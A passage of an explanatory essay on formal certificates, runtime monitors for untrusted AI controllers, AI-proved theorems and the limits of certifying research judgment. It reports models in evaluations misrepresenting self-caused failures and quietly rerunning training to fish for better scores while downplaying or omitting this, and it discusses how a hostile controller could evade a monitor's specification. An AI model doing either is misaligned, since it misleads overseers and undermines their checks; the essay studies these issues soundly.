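which is about the same as keeping it. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, breaking it is worth 1.07, so a state gains by cheating. Dalrymple's own estimate of catastrophe is now below 5 per cent, although he wasn't estimating the risk of an unrestrained race in particular. Better hardware can reduce a cheat's chance of winning by exposing the violation early, but it can't make governments more worried about AI.

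### A certificate for a controller

A control policy needs a certificate that covers every future moment. Suppose a drone should follow a line and must never drift more than 4 metres from it. Let x be its distance from the line, positive on one side and negative on the other. Once a second, the controller halves the distance, and the wind then moves the drone by some amount w:

x' = 0.5x + w, where |w| ≤ 1.

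Here x' is the distance one second later. The AI that designed the controller supplies a certificate, the set of positions with |x| ≤ 2. Without simulating a flight or predicting the wind, a checker can confirm that the drone starts within the set, that the whole set is safe because 2 is less than 4, and that the drone can't leave it. In the worst case, the drone is 2 metres away and the wind pushes it outwards by 1 metre, so the new distance is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The drone is therefore still within the set after one second, and by the same argument after any number of seconds.

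Now suppose the wind can move the drone by 3 metres. Starting on the line, the drone could be 3 metres away after one second and 0.5 × 3 + 3 = 4.5 metres away after two. The proof was correct, but the drone has left the safe range because the assumption about the wind was false. By the same equation, if the wind can move the drone by up to W metres, the smallest set the drone can't leave is |x| ≤ 2W, so the controller is safe for any W up to 2. Engineers still have to find out whether the wind stays within that limit.

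For more complicated systems, the certificate is usually a function. A *barrier function* B assigns a number to each state. It must be zero or less wherever the system can start and positive in every unsafe state. Whenever it is zero or less, it must also be zero or less at the next step under every permitted disturbance. The system can then never reach an unsafe state. For the drone, B(x) = x² − 4 works, since it is zero or less exactly when |x| ≤ 2.

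A *Lyapunov function* shows that a system settles into a desired state, such as a power grid returning to its normal frequency after a generator fails. The function is zero at that state and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. Without wind, V(x) = x² works for the drone, because each step halves x and so divides V by four. If wind can push the drone up to 1 metre per step, V is guaranteed to fall only while the drone is more than 2 metres from the line, so the drone will approach that range but may never settle on the line.

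Some certificates instead limit the probability that a system will ever become unsafe. Suppose a function of the system's state is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. If its starting value is 0.01, that probability is at most 1 per cent. The limit holds only if the model of the random disturbances is right.

Nobody can write such a function by hand for a large system with a neural network in control. Engineers can instead train another neural network to serve as the function, called a *neural certificate*. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann calls this approach promising because checking a certificate is far easier than finding one. But checking can still be hard, because the conditions must hold in every state, and a neural network that satisfies them at a million test points might violate them between two of those points. A simple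 checker could divide the possible states into small boxes and prove the conditions for each box, but ten variables with 100 intervals each would produce 10^20 boxes. Better methods use large boxes where they can, but checking a neural certificate is still much harder than checking the steps of an ordinary proof.

### Running a controller that nobody has verified

The *simplex design* combines a runtime monitor with a backup controller that has been proved safe. An advanced controller, which may be an AI, runs the system only while the backup could still bring it back to safety.

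The halving rule can serve as the drone's backup. With wind of up to 1 metre, it keeps the drone safe from any starting point within 4 metres, because 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. The monitor therefore needs to check only that the AI's next move, plus 1 metre of wind, would leave the drone within 4 metres. Suppose the AI proposes drifting to 2.5 metres to save fuel. The wind could take the drone to 3.5 metres at most, so the monitor allows the move. If the AI then aims for 3.4 metres, the wind could take the drone to 4.4. The monitor blocks the move and uses the backup instead, which brings the drone from at most 3.5 metres to within 2.75.

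A monitor that predicts further ahead has more time to switch to the backup, but the range of possible outcomes grows with each step, so it may interrupt the AI more often. A cautious model can also cause more interruptions. If engineers assume far stronger wind than ever occurs, the backup will do much of the flying and the AI's skill will be wasted.

This design suits an untrusted AI because the monitor checks each command regardless of how the AI chose it. The guarantee covers only what the engineers specified, so a hostile controller that stayed within the 4 metres could still waste fuel or wear out the motors for years without triggering the backup.

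### Power grids and aircraft

ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft, used 45 neural networks with 300 artificial neurons each. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of these networks, including that one of them advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. This theorem covers the advice but not the flight that follows, and it does not show how many collisions the system would prevent. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model, which has billions of adjustable numbers.

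The DARPA helicopter, which completed its route under attack, provides better evidence of a practical benefit, although its proofs covered only software.

The benefit for power grids is still a forecast. Ammann lists grid balancing among uses that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and wants to certify systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup. Her programme now focuses on cybersecurity and plans to move to energy and transport as its tools improve. Even a successful grid certificate would protect mainly against bad control decisions, and would not stop someone from cutting a cable or stealing an operator's password.

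Size may be less of an obstacle than it appears, because engineers can sometimes certify a grid region by region. Suppose two regions affect each other, and their deviations from normal, x and y, follow

x' = 0.5x + 0.25y + w and y' = 0.5y + 0.25x + v,

where the disturbances w and v are never larger than 0.5. If both deviations are at most 2 now, each is at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 at the next step. The engineers in each region need only their own equation and a promise that the other region's deviation is at most 2. This works because the regions affect each other weakly. If the 0.25 were 0.75, the same calculation would give 3, and neither region could keep its promise. Real grids can behave like this in an emergency, when one line fails and the extra load makes others fail too.

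### DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis is the hardest case. Companies and laboratories use machines that make DNA to order, and someone could misuse them to make a dangerous virus. *Provably safe systems* proposes that these machines should run only when given a proof of safety. This requirement would be one of several barriers against an attack, along with similar rules for the AI that designs the virus and the drones that spread it.

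Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Nobody designed the human body, and scientists don't yet know what all its DNA does, so they can't write down everything that new DNA might do there. The number of years is rhetorical, and AI could reduce it, but Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof would have to cover a sequence's effects on every human body. A proof about a processor has a much narrower scope because it covers one circuit that engineers designed and can describe completely.

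Ammann suggests a much narrower test in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect it, so a proof that none of the virus's proteins can open any human cell would show that it won't infect people. Nobody would need to predict how an illness would develop. This test is another sound over-approximation, and it would also block some useful products, such as gene therapies that have to enter cells. She would allow synthesis of these only if scientists had already found an antibody that neutralises the protein. She admits that the scheme is too hard for current technology.

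The narrower test at least has a specification that biologists could argue about. A sequence that passed could still be unsafe, because the test doesn't cover toxins or crop diseases. The test also needs a model of how proteins interact that never misses a dangerous case. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would be useful to a drug company, but a hostile AI could search for the cases it gets wrong, and a released virus, unlike the drone, has no backup controller.

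Engineers could use existing methods to prove a simpler claim, that a machine makes only sequences that an approved screening service has checked and signed. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions a similar guarantee, that nobody has flagged a sequence as potentially dangerous. The first guarantee concerns software and signatures, so proving it requires no model of the human body. It would prevent an intruder from bypassing the screening by sending commands to the machine, but the screening could still miss a dangerous sequence, and the proof wouldn't apply to machines without the signature check.

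## What machine-checked mathematics has changed

Mathematics is the easiest kind of output to certify, because checking a proof requires neither a model of the human body nor a factory inspection. It is also the only kind of output that the oracle in Yudkowsky's dialogue could produce. When he wrote the dialogue, nobody could judge from experience what such a machine would be worth, but some experience now exists. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settle 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

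A theorem can give people new power by providing a faster algorithm, by changing what cryptographers can safely assume, or by helping researchers decide what to investigate next. The results of autumn 2026 have had very different effects in these three areas.

### Faster algorithms

3-SAT is the logic problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition involves three variables, for example "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n steps. In August 2026, the best general method took about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, so each extra variable added about 31 per cent to the work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth, because for some constant c greater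 than 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis in October. Anthropic's model found its algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input, according to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from smaller factors, it is

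2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a fixed number. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn, however small c is. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker formula that still refutes the hypothesis.

The fraction shrinks so slowly that the algorithm has no practical use. Even if C were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the algorithm would not overtake the 1.307^n method until n reached about 10^168, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The real algorithm is much slower. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the paper's own settings that it tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Voss reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026) that Anthropic's version beats brute force only above 10^10,000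 variables.

Practical SAT solvers, on which many automatic verification tools depend, instead learn from failed guesses. Whenever a series of guesses fails, the solver records a new condition that rules out similar failures. This method can still take exponential time on the worst inputs, but it works well on many large engineering problems. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat it.

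A faster way to multiply matrices could matter more, because matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in AI. The ordinary method needs n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to 2.37117 in August, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October with a method formalised in Lean. OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is the limit. Bill Gasarch explains in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that any circuit using only the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, that minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method.

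A real computer may not be able to close much of that gap. The record-holding methods since the late 1980s have all been "galactic algorithms", which are faster only on inputs too large for any computer, and Gasarch doesn't suggest that this one is different. The lower bound doesn't cover circuits that work directly on bits, so a faster method using such circuits remains possible.

Other improvements are too small to notice. One October paper computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps instead of n log n. For a billion data points, this would save about one step in three trillion if the constants were equal. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem,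 while the previous record was slower by a factor of at most 4 for any network that could exist. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then checked and simplified the argument themselves.

Three days after OpenAI's release, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in his post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. But he argues that direct practical implications are the wrong way to judge mathematics. He is sure that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 solutions, they would find practical uses for some of them.

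Even settling whether P equals NP, the most famous question still open, might change little in practice. P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the answer could be yes, but with an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. It could also be no, while SAT solvers and neural networks go on solving the problems people care about. He can now think of hardly anything besides codebreaking that would require P = NP.

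### What cryptographers can still assume

Most encryption depends on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. Cryptographers trust these problems because many people have tried and failed to find a fast way to solve them, so a new algorithm could make a cipher unsafe without warning. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is also an unproven assumption about hardness, but disproving it doesn't threaten the ciphers in use.

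The algorithm's running time depends on the number of variables, and translating another problem into 3-SAT usually adds many. Suppose an attacker wants a 128-bit key, and describing the cipher as a 3-SAT formula takes 10,000 variables. Even an algorithm that needed only 2^(n/10) steps for n variables would take 2^1,000 steps, while trying every key takes 2^128. For the same reason, according to Computational Complexity, the refutation gives nothing new for standard problems such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities.

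A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not break encryption. An attacker can already run any known code-breaking method that works if the hypothesis is true, so only a new method would help.

Anthropic published new methods on 30 November, in four papers about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, where some questions about distance seem very hard to answer. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on this difficulty to resist future quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the two standards. The other three contain results that support their security. Such an attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and nobody has built a quantum computer that could threaten modern encryption.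 Knodel points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026) that weakening an assumption does not necessarily break a standard built on it.

Two days later, the US National Security Agency asked the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Many people connected this advice with the lattice papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI then said jointly that the agency was referring to separate weaknesses their researchers had found, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026). As of 5 December, no one was publicly known to have broken encryption in use. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson sees no immediate threat but considers the preparations urgent.

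The two companies have not published these findings, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. Outsiders also don't know whether anyone has machine-checked the results, so it is unclear how far the findings count as evidence about a theorem machine. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that the findings prompted the official warnings. If so, they have already influenced government policy more than any of the famous theorems.

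### Knowledge that guides research

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems for which people would accept a nearly perfect answer. One such problem is splitting the members of a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. The best known fast method guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP.

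OpenAI proved the conjecture in October and supplied a Lean certificate. According to Aaronson, many researchers had doubted the conjecture, so the proof settled a disagreement. Algorithm designers can now stop looking for better worst-case guarantees on many problems, though they can still look for methods that do better on the inputs they actually have.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, again with Lean certificates. The result concerns two formulas that turn a table of numbers into a single number. For a table with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's result that any method of computing the permanent using only addition and multiplication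 needs at least 2^(C(log n)^(4/3)) operations for a table with n rows, where C is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

This rules out an efficient method of that kind, but the number of operations actually required remains almost completely unknown. If C were 1, a table with 1,024 rows would need at least three million operations, while the best known method takes roughly 10^308. Fortnow calls it the year's most important result in his field, "for now", and still considers P versus NP far out of reach. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP dropped from 97 to 95 per cent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then rose to 96 after this proof.

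The Riemann hypothesis is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge and Claude's November proof covers a generalised version. Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI had already proved a weaker statement with most of the same implications for number theory.

The new proof of the generalised hypothesis guarantees that a test Gary Miller published in 1976 identifies prime numbers with certainty, but it gives programmers of cryptographic software no reason to use the test, which is slow. For a number of 2,048 bits, it may need about four million separate checks. Cryptographic software usually makes a few dozen random checks instead, and after 40 of them, a number that isn't prime has less than one chance in 10^24 of passing.

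Refuting a false belief may help researchers more than confirming a true one. The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, and biologists use similar measures to compare DNA. The standard method takes about n² steps for sequences of n letters, or a trillion steps for a million letters. Researchers had proved that no method could be substantially faster if a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. That form is now known to be false too, so their theorem is no longer a reason to stop looking for a faster method. Computational Complexity cautions that the conclusions drawn from the two hypotheses may still be true, and other arguments may support them.

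### Who chose the problems and who understood the answers

People chose the famous statements, some of them very old, such as the hypothesis Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received, so it must have received more than 3,700. This part of the work resembles the proof-only restriction, since people supplied the statements and a checker could confirm many of the answers.

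The specification gap, the difference between what a formal statement says and what it is meant to say, is unusually small in mathematics. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, so anyone who suspects that a formal version is wrong can check it against that meaning. Szeider made this kind of check for OpenAI's work on 3-SAT and confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result.

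Formalisation can still be surprisingly laborious. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow notes that an earlier proof of his assumed, without saying so, that a computer can combine some simple operations in a reasonable time. This is obvious to any expert but very complicated to prove in Lean. He offered this difficulty as a reason why some of OpenAI's October results had no Lean proof, including one that randomness doesn't help computers with very little memory. OpenAI released a Lean proof of that result before he published the post.

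By 20 November, people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate but none that had one, according to Aaronson. He still thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false. Mathematicians have also started to wait for Lean to check their results before publishing. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a full Lean version. Tristan Buckmaster published three related results the same day but held back a fourth because its Lean verification hadn't finished, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

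People can accept a certified theorem without understanding its proof, but they can't reuse the proof's ideas without understanding them. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI. When she asked Astra for two basic claims about one component, it had to piece them together from all over the paper. She also found what she called "a completely new bizarre code" at the centre of the proof. The site that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

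People often find simpler proofs or clearer explanations soon after they learn that a result is true. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within two days of the announcement. In August, Terence Tao published what he called a "digestion" of the proof of Sendov's conjecture, a statement about polynomials, as Gasarch recounts in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026). Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that people's first proofs are often messy too, and that he gave up on fully understanding some of them. But Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to absorb the 17.4 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis.

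The proof-only restriction would make this harder. The researchers read papers in English and asked AI systems to explain them, and neither source comes with a certificate. Under the restriction, they would receive only a formal proof, perhaps millions of lines long. If they deleted it to stop the AI from passing them a hidden message, they would learn that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false but not how the algorithm works. They could instead keep the proof and have a weaker AI they trust explain it. This would probably be slower than taking explanations from the original AI, but safer, because they could formalize any doubtful claim and check it.

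### Decades for mathematics and weeks for safety

Bob, the sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue, expected decades of progress in some fields of mathematics but at most a month in the theory of safe AI. Fortnow's "three decades" fits Bob's prediction for mathematics well, at least in theoretical computer science. But Fortnow was counting solved problems, and the field has advanced much less in what researchers themselves understand and can build on.

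The second half remains largely untested. OpenAI's results answered open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but Fortnow and Aaronson report no similar attempt on a list of theorems about AI safety. They were writing about their own field, so their silence is weak evidence that nobody has tried. In December, after all these proofs, Fortnow wrote that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do". A theory that explained this would help anyone trying to prove that a neural network is safe.

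Bob would explain this by saying that nobody has turned the question into a precise conjecture. Suppose safety researchers wrote down 100 precise statements whose proofs would help them. At somewhat under OpenAI's 10 per cent success rate, a machine might settle several, which could easily be worth more than a month of work. But famous mathematical problems came out of a long process of trying definitions and discarding bad ones, and safety researchers would have to go through much of that process before they could write their statements.

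Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct. Mathematicians later adopted it, and AI systems now write proofs about both code and mathematics. Claude's proofs about the OSS-Fuzz libraries are much less impressive as mathematics than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be, but engineers already knew what they wanted to prove, and the work exposed bugs that people can fix.

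## Research judgment and strategic advice, which proofs cannot certify

The head of a safety laboratory choosing next year's projects has no statement to give a prover, unlike the engineers who verified the OSS-Fuzz libraries. An AI restricted to proofs can't help with that choice, or with any other work that a proof can't certify. How much this limits the AI's value depends on how much of the work is like that, and on whether easily produced proofs can reduce that share.

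### Why some work has no certificate

A certificate needs a specification that people accept before they see the answer. Nobody can write one for a question such as "is this problem worth studying?", because good researchers disagree and can't state a rule that would settle it. Other questions have clear answers that arrive too late. In 2050 people will know whether a policy adopted in 2027 prevented a catastrophe before 2050, but they need to choose the policy in 2027. Some answers also depend on what people will do, including how they respond to the advice. If a government adviser predicts that a bank will fail and the prediction leaks, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

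Most real tasks combine questions of judgment with parts that a program can check. When researchers are choosing a problem, a prover can show that one conjecture implies another, so proving the stronger one would settle both. It can also show that a requirement is too weak by proving that a useless program satisfies it. But it can't show that anyone would be better off knowing the answer. Yudkowsky's Bob made a similar point about thinking up theorems.

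A certificate can establish that a reported average follows from the recorded data, but not that the experiment measured what the experimenters intended. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. That conclusion would have been wrong even with a valid proof that the figure was exactly 22 per cent.

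Once people know about a mistake of interpretation, they can sometimes write a specification that rules it out. Suppose a new training method does nothing, but chance moves each run's score up or down with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the true average, and a researcher who publishes only that run will appear to have made progress. A program could prevent this by checking that the published score is the average of every run in a tamper-proof log, but that check wouldn't catch a badly chosen token budget.

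Similarly, a program can check only part of a forecast. If the computing used to train the largest models grows fourfold each year, it will be 100 times today's level in about three years and four months. A program can check that arithmetic, but no one can confirm the growth rate until those years have passed. Many of the forecasts that governments need can't be confirmed even afterward, because they compare two policies and only one of them goes into effect.

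An AI could use a formal model of a country's taxes to prove that a reform would cost no household more than 2 per cent of its income, provided everyone works and spends as before. But policy advice is mostly about how people will change their behaviour. Strategic advice is harder still, because rivals may change theirs to defeat the plan. For example, a proof checker could confirm the algebra in Dalrymple's two-player model of restricted AI, but not his guesses about what the players believed.

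### How much the remaining work slows everything down

Suppose a project takes one unit of time and AI makes a share c of the work free. The rest still takes 1 − c, so the project goes

1/(1 − c)

times as fast. If half the work becomes free, it goes twice as fast, and if 90 per cent does, ten times. Computer scientists know this as a case of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computers inspired in the 1960s. If the share becomes s times faster instead of free, the factor is 1/(1 − c + c/s). With c at 90 per cent and s at 10, it is only about 5.3.

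AI can also create work. If people have to check what it produces, and the checking takes a further share v of the original time, the factor falls to 1/(1 − c + v). The last column assumes that v is 5 per cent:

| Share of work that becomes free | Speed-up without checking by people | Speed-up with checking by people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 1.8 |
| 75 per cent | 4 | 3.3 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 6.7 |
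| 99 per cent | 100 | 17 |

Checking matters little at first but a great deal once AI does nearly all the work. This favors certificates, which bring v close to zero for the work they cover. But certificates can't raise c above the share of work that people know how to specify.

The formula treats c as fixed, and this can be badly wrong, because people use judgment partly to avoid wasted effort. Imagine 20 ideas for an algorithm, of which one works, and each takes a month to test. Someone choosing at random needs 10.5 months on average. A researcher with good taste might need three, so good taste saves seven and a half months. If AI can test all 20 in an afternoon, good taste saves almost no time. Something like this happened in October. Failed attempts used only computing power, so OpenAI didn't have to judge which of several thousand open problems were within reach.

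Trying everything works only when there is a quick test for success. If a person needs a week to decide whether each of the 20 results means anything, AI saves a few months of testing but adds 20 weeks of reading. Trying everything also fails when there are too many combinations to try. A research programme with ten decisions and five options for each has almost ten million possible paths, many of which would take years to evaluate.

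The formula can also mislead because the mix of work changes. When code becomes easy to produce, people write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Some are valuable but many aren't, so the amount of code grows much faster than the amount learned.

### What tests of AI at research have found

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the results against what they would expect from a colleague, with 100 per cent meaning that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would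 have rejected these outputs or asked for changes if a person had submitted them.

Epoch published another round in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

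"None" slightly understates the models' ability, because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt. The top score also rose by 17 points in under a month. If the two rounds are comparable, AI is improving quickly even at work that nobody can certify. The gap between two models that tie on benchmarks suggests that automatically graded tests are a poor guide to such work. And if models prefer their own weaker output, people can't simply ask another copy of the model to judge it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026) similarly warns against trusting an AI reviewer of AI-written papers in isolation.

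METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

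The estimate covers only tasks with clear goals, so it doesn't show that the models' judgment is improving at the same rate. It does show that research can speed up a great deal while people still make many of the decisions. If 80 per cent of a doubling is due to AI, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By the bottleneck formula, the speedup would be the same if 44 per cent of the work took no time.

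Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If that 26 per cent had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which may account for much of any speedup beyond that. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People also supervised the work that Claude led. In April, Anthropic described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". The September estimate suggests that Claude's role is extending beyond execution, but a model can lead a project without having decided that the project was worth doing.

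METR has also tried to measure the two kinds of work separately. In a randomised pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster, a task that can be graded by timing the script. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. On a more open-ended task, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which success metrics to focus on and which information to prioritise.

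Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's latest round of tests on 20 November. Some tasks called for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. According to Newsroom America, models lag on such tasks because developers train them by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when success is vague or slow to appear.

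Whether a task has a checkable answer is only a rough guide to whether AI can do it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, even though monitoring seems to require more interpretation than coding.

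Epoch's InnovationEval tested models on a whole research project. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved at most 35 per cent of the original technique's gains, or 15 per cent after adjusting for Sol's slower training, and probably did so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none of the gains. Both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its report at all.

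The project had a numerical goal, so a strict specification could have excluded the reruns. A specification against the models' other misleading habit would have been harder to write. They described mechanisms in detail without making clear that these were unhelpful, borrowed or both. Epoch's researchers had to check every result, and that checking is the extra work v in the formula. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it, so having the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

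### The argument over automating alignment research

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, includes a lot of work that proofs cannot certify. Many researchers hope AI will do alignment research, because people may not finish it in time. In his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts this research by how people can evaluate it. Some of it improves a metric that everyone can watch. Some is ordinary science, which people can test with experiments and formal methods. The rest is conceptual, and people have to evaluate it mostly through arguments and their own judgment.

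Researchers can test a tool for detecting when a model is lying by measuring how often it is right about statements they know to be true or false. But whether it would still work on a far more capable model, which might have learned to avoid detection, is a conceptual question. By the time anyone could test that directly, a wrong answer might be disastrous.

Carlsmith thinks conceptual work is the hardest to evaluate. He suggests automating empirical work first and using the results to get better at judging AI's conceptual work. For example, researchers could test a method for supervising AI by using questions whose answers experts know but the supervisors don't. If the supervisors reach the right answers even when an AI tries to mislead them, people have some reason to use the method on questions no expert can answer. They still have to judge whether the test questions were similar enough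 to the new ones.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, is much more doubtful. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he argues that a person's own expertise limits what they can get from outsourcing. People who don't understand a problem tend to ask for the wrong thing, and can't tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he adds that failing to spot a bad answer could be fatal even if the AI isn't plotting anything. An AI trained to produce work that people approve of might supply a plausible solution with a flaw nobody notices, and people might then rely on it to build something much more powerful.

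One reply, from Christiano, is that judging work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made the same argument in 2022 and expected AI assistants to make judging easier still. Human researchers also have to evaluate each other's conceptual work, and the field has made some progress despite its disagreements. But Epoch's results support part of Wentworth's worry. Its staff could catch the misleading claims because they understood the subject and had a published paper to compare them with. Both advantages would be weaker in a field where experts disagree about what a solution would look like.

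Restricting an AI to machine-checked proofs rules out proofs that only look correct, but it leaves conceptual work and the interpretation of experiments to people. If those tasks make up 30 per cent of alignment research, even a perfect prover that did everything else instantly could speed it up by at most 3.3 times. If they make up 10 per cent of the research that makes AI more capable, that research could go up to ten times as fast. Both percentages are invented, but capability research has more measurable targets, so a machine limited to checkable work could plausibly help it more than it helps alignment research.

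### Partial substitutes for a certificate

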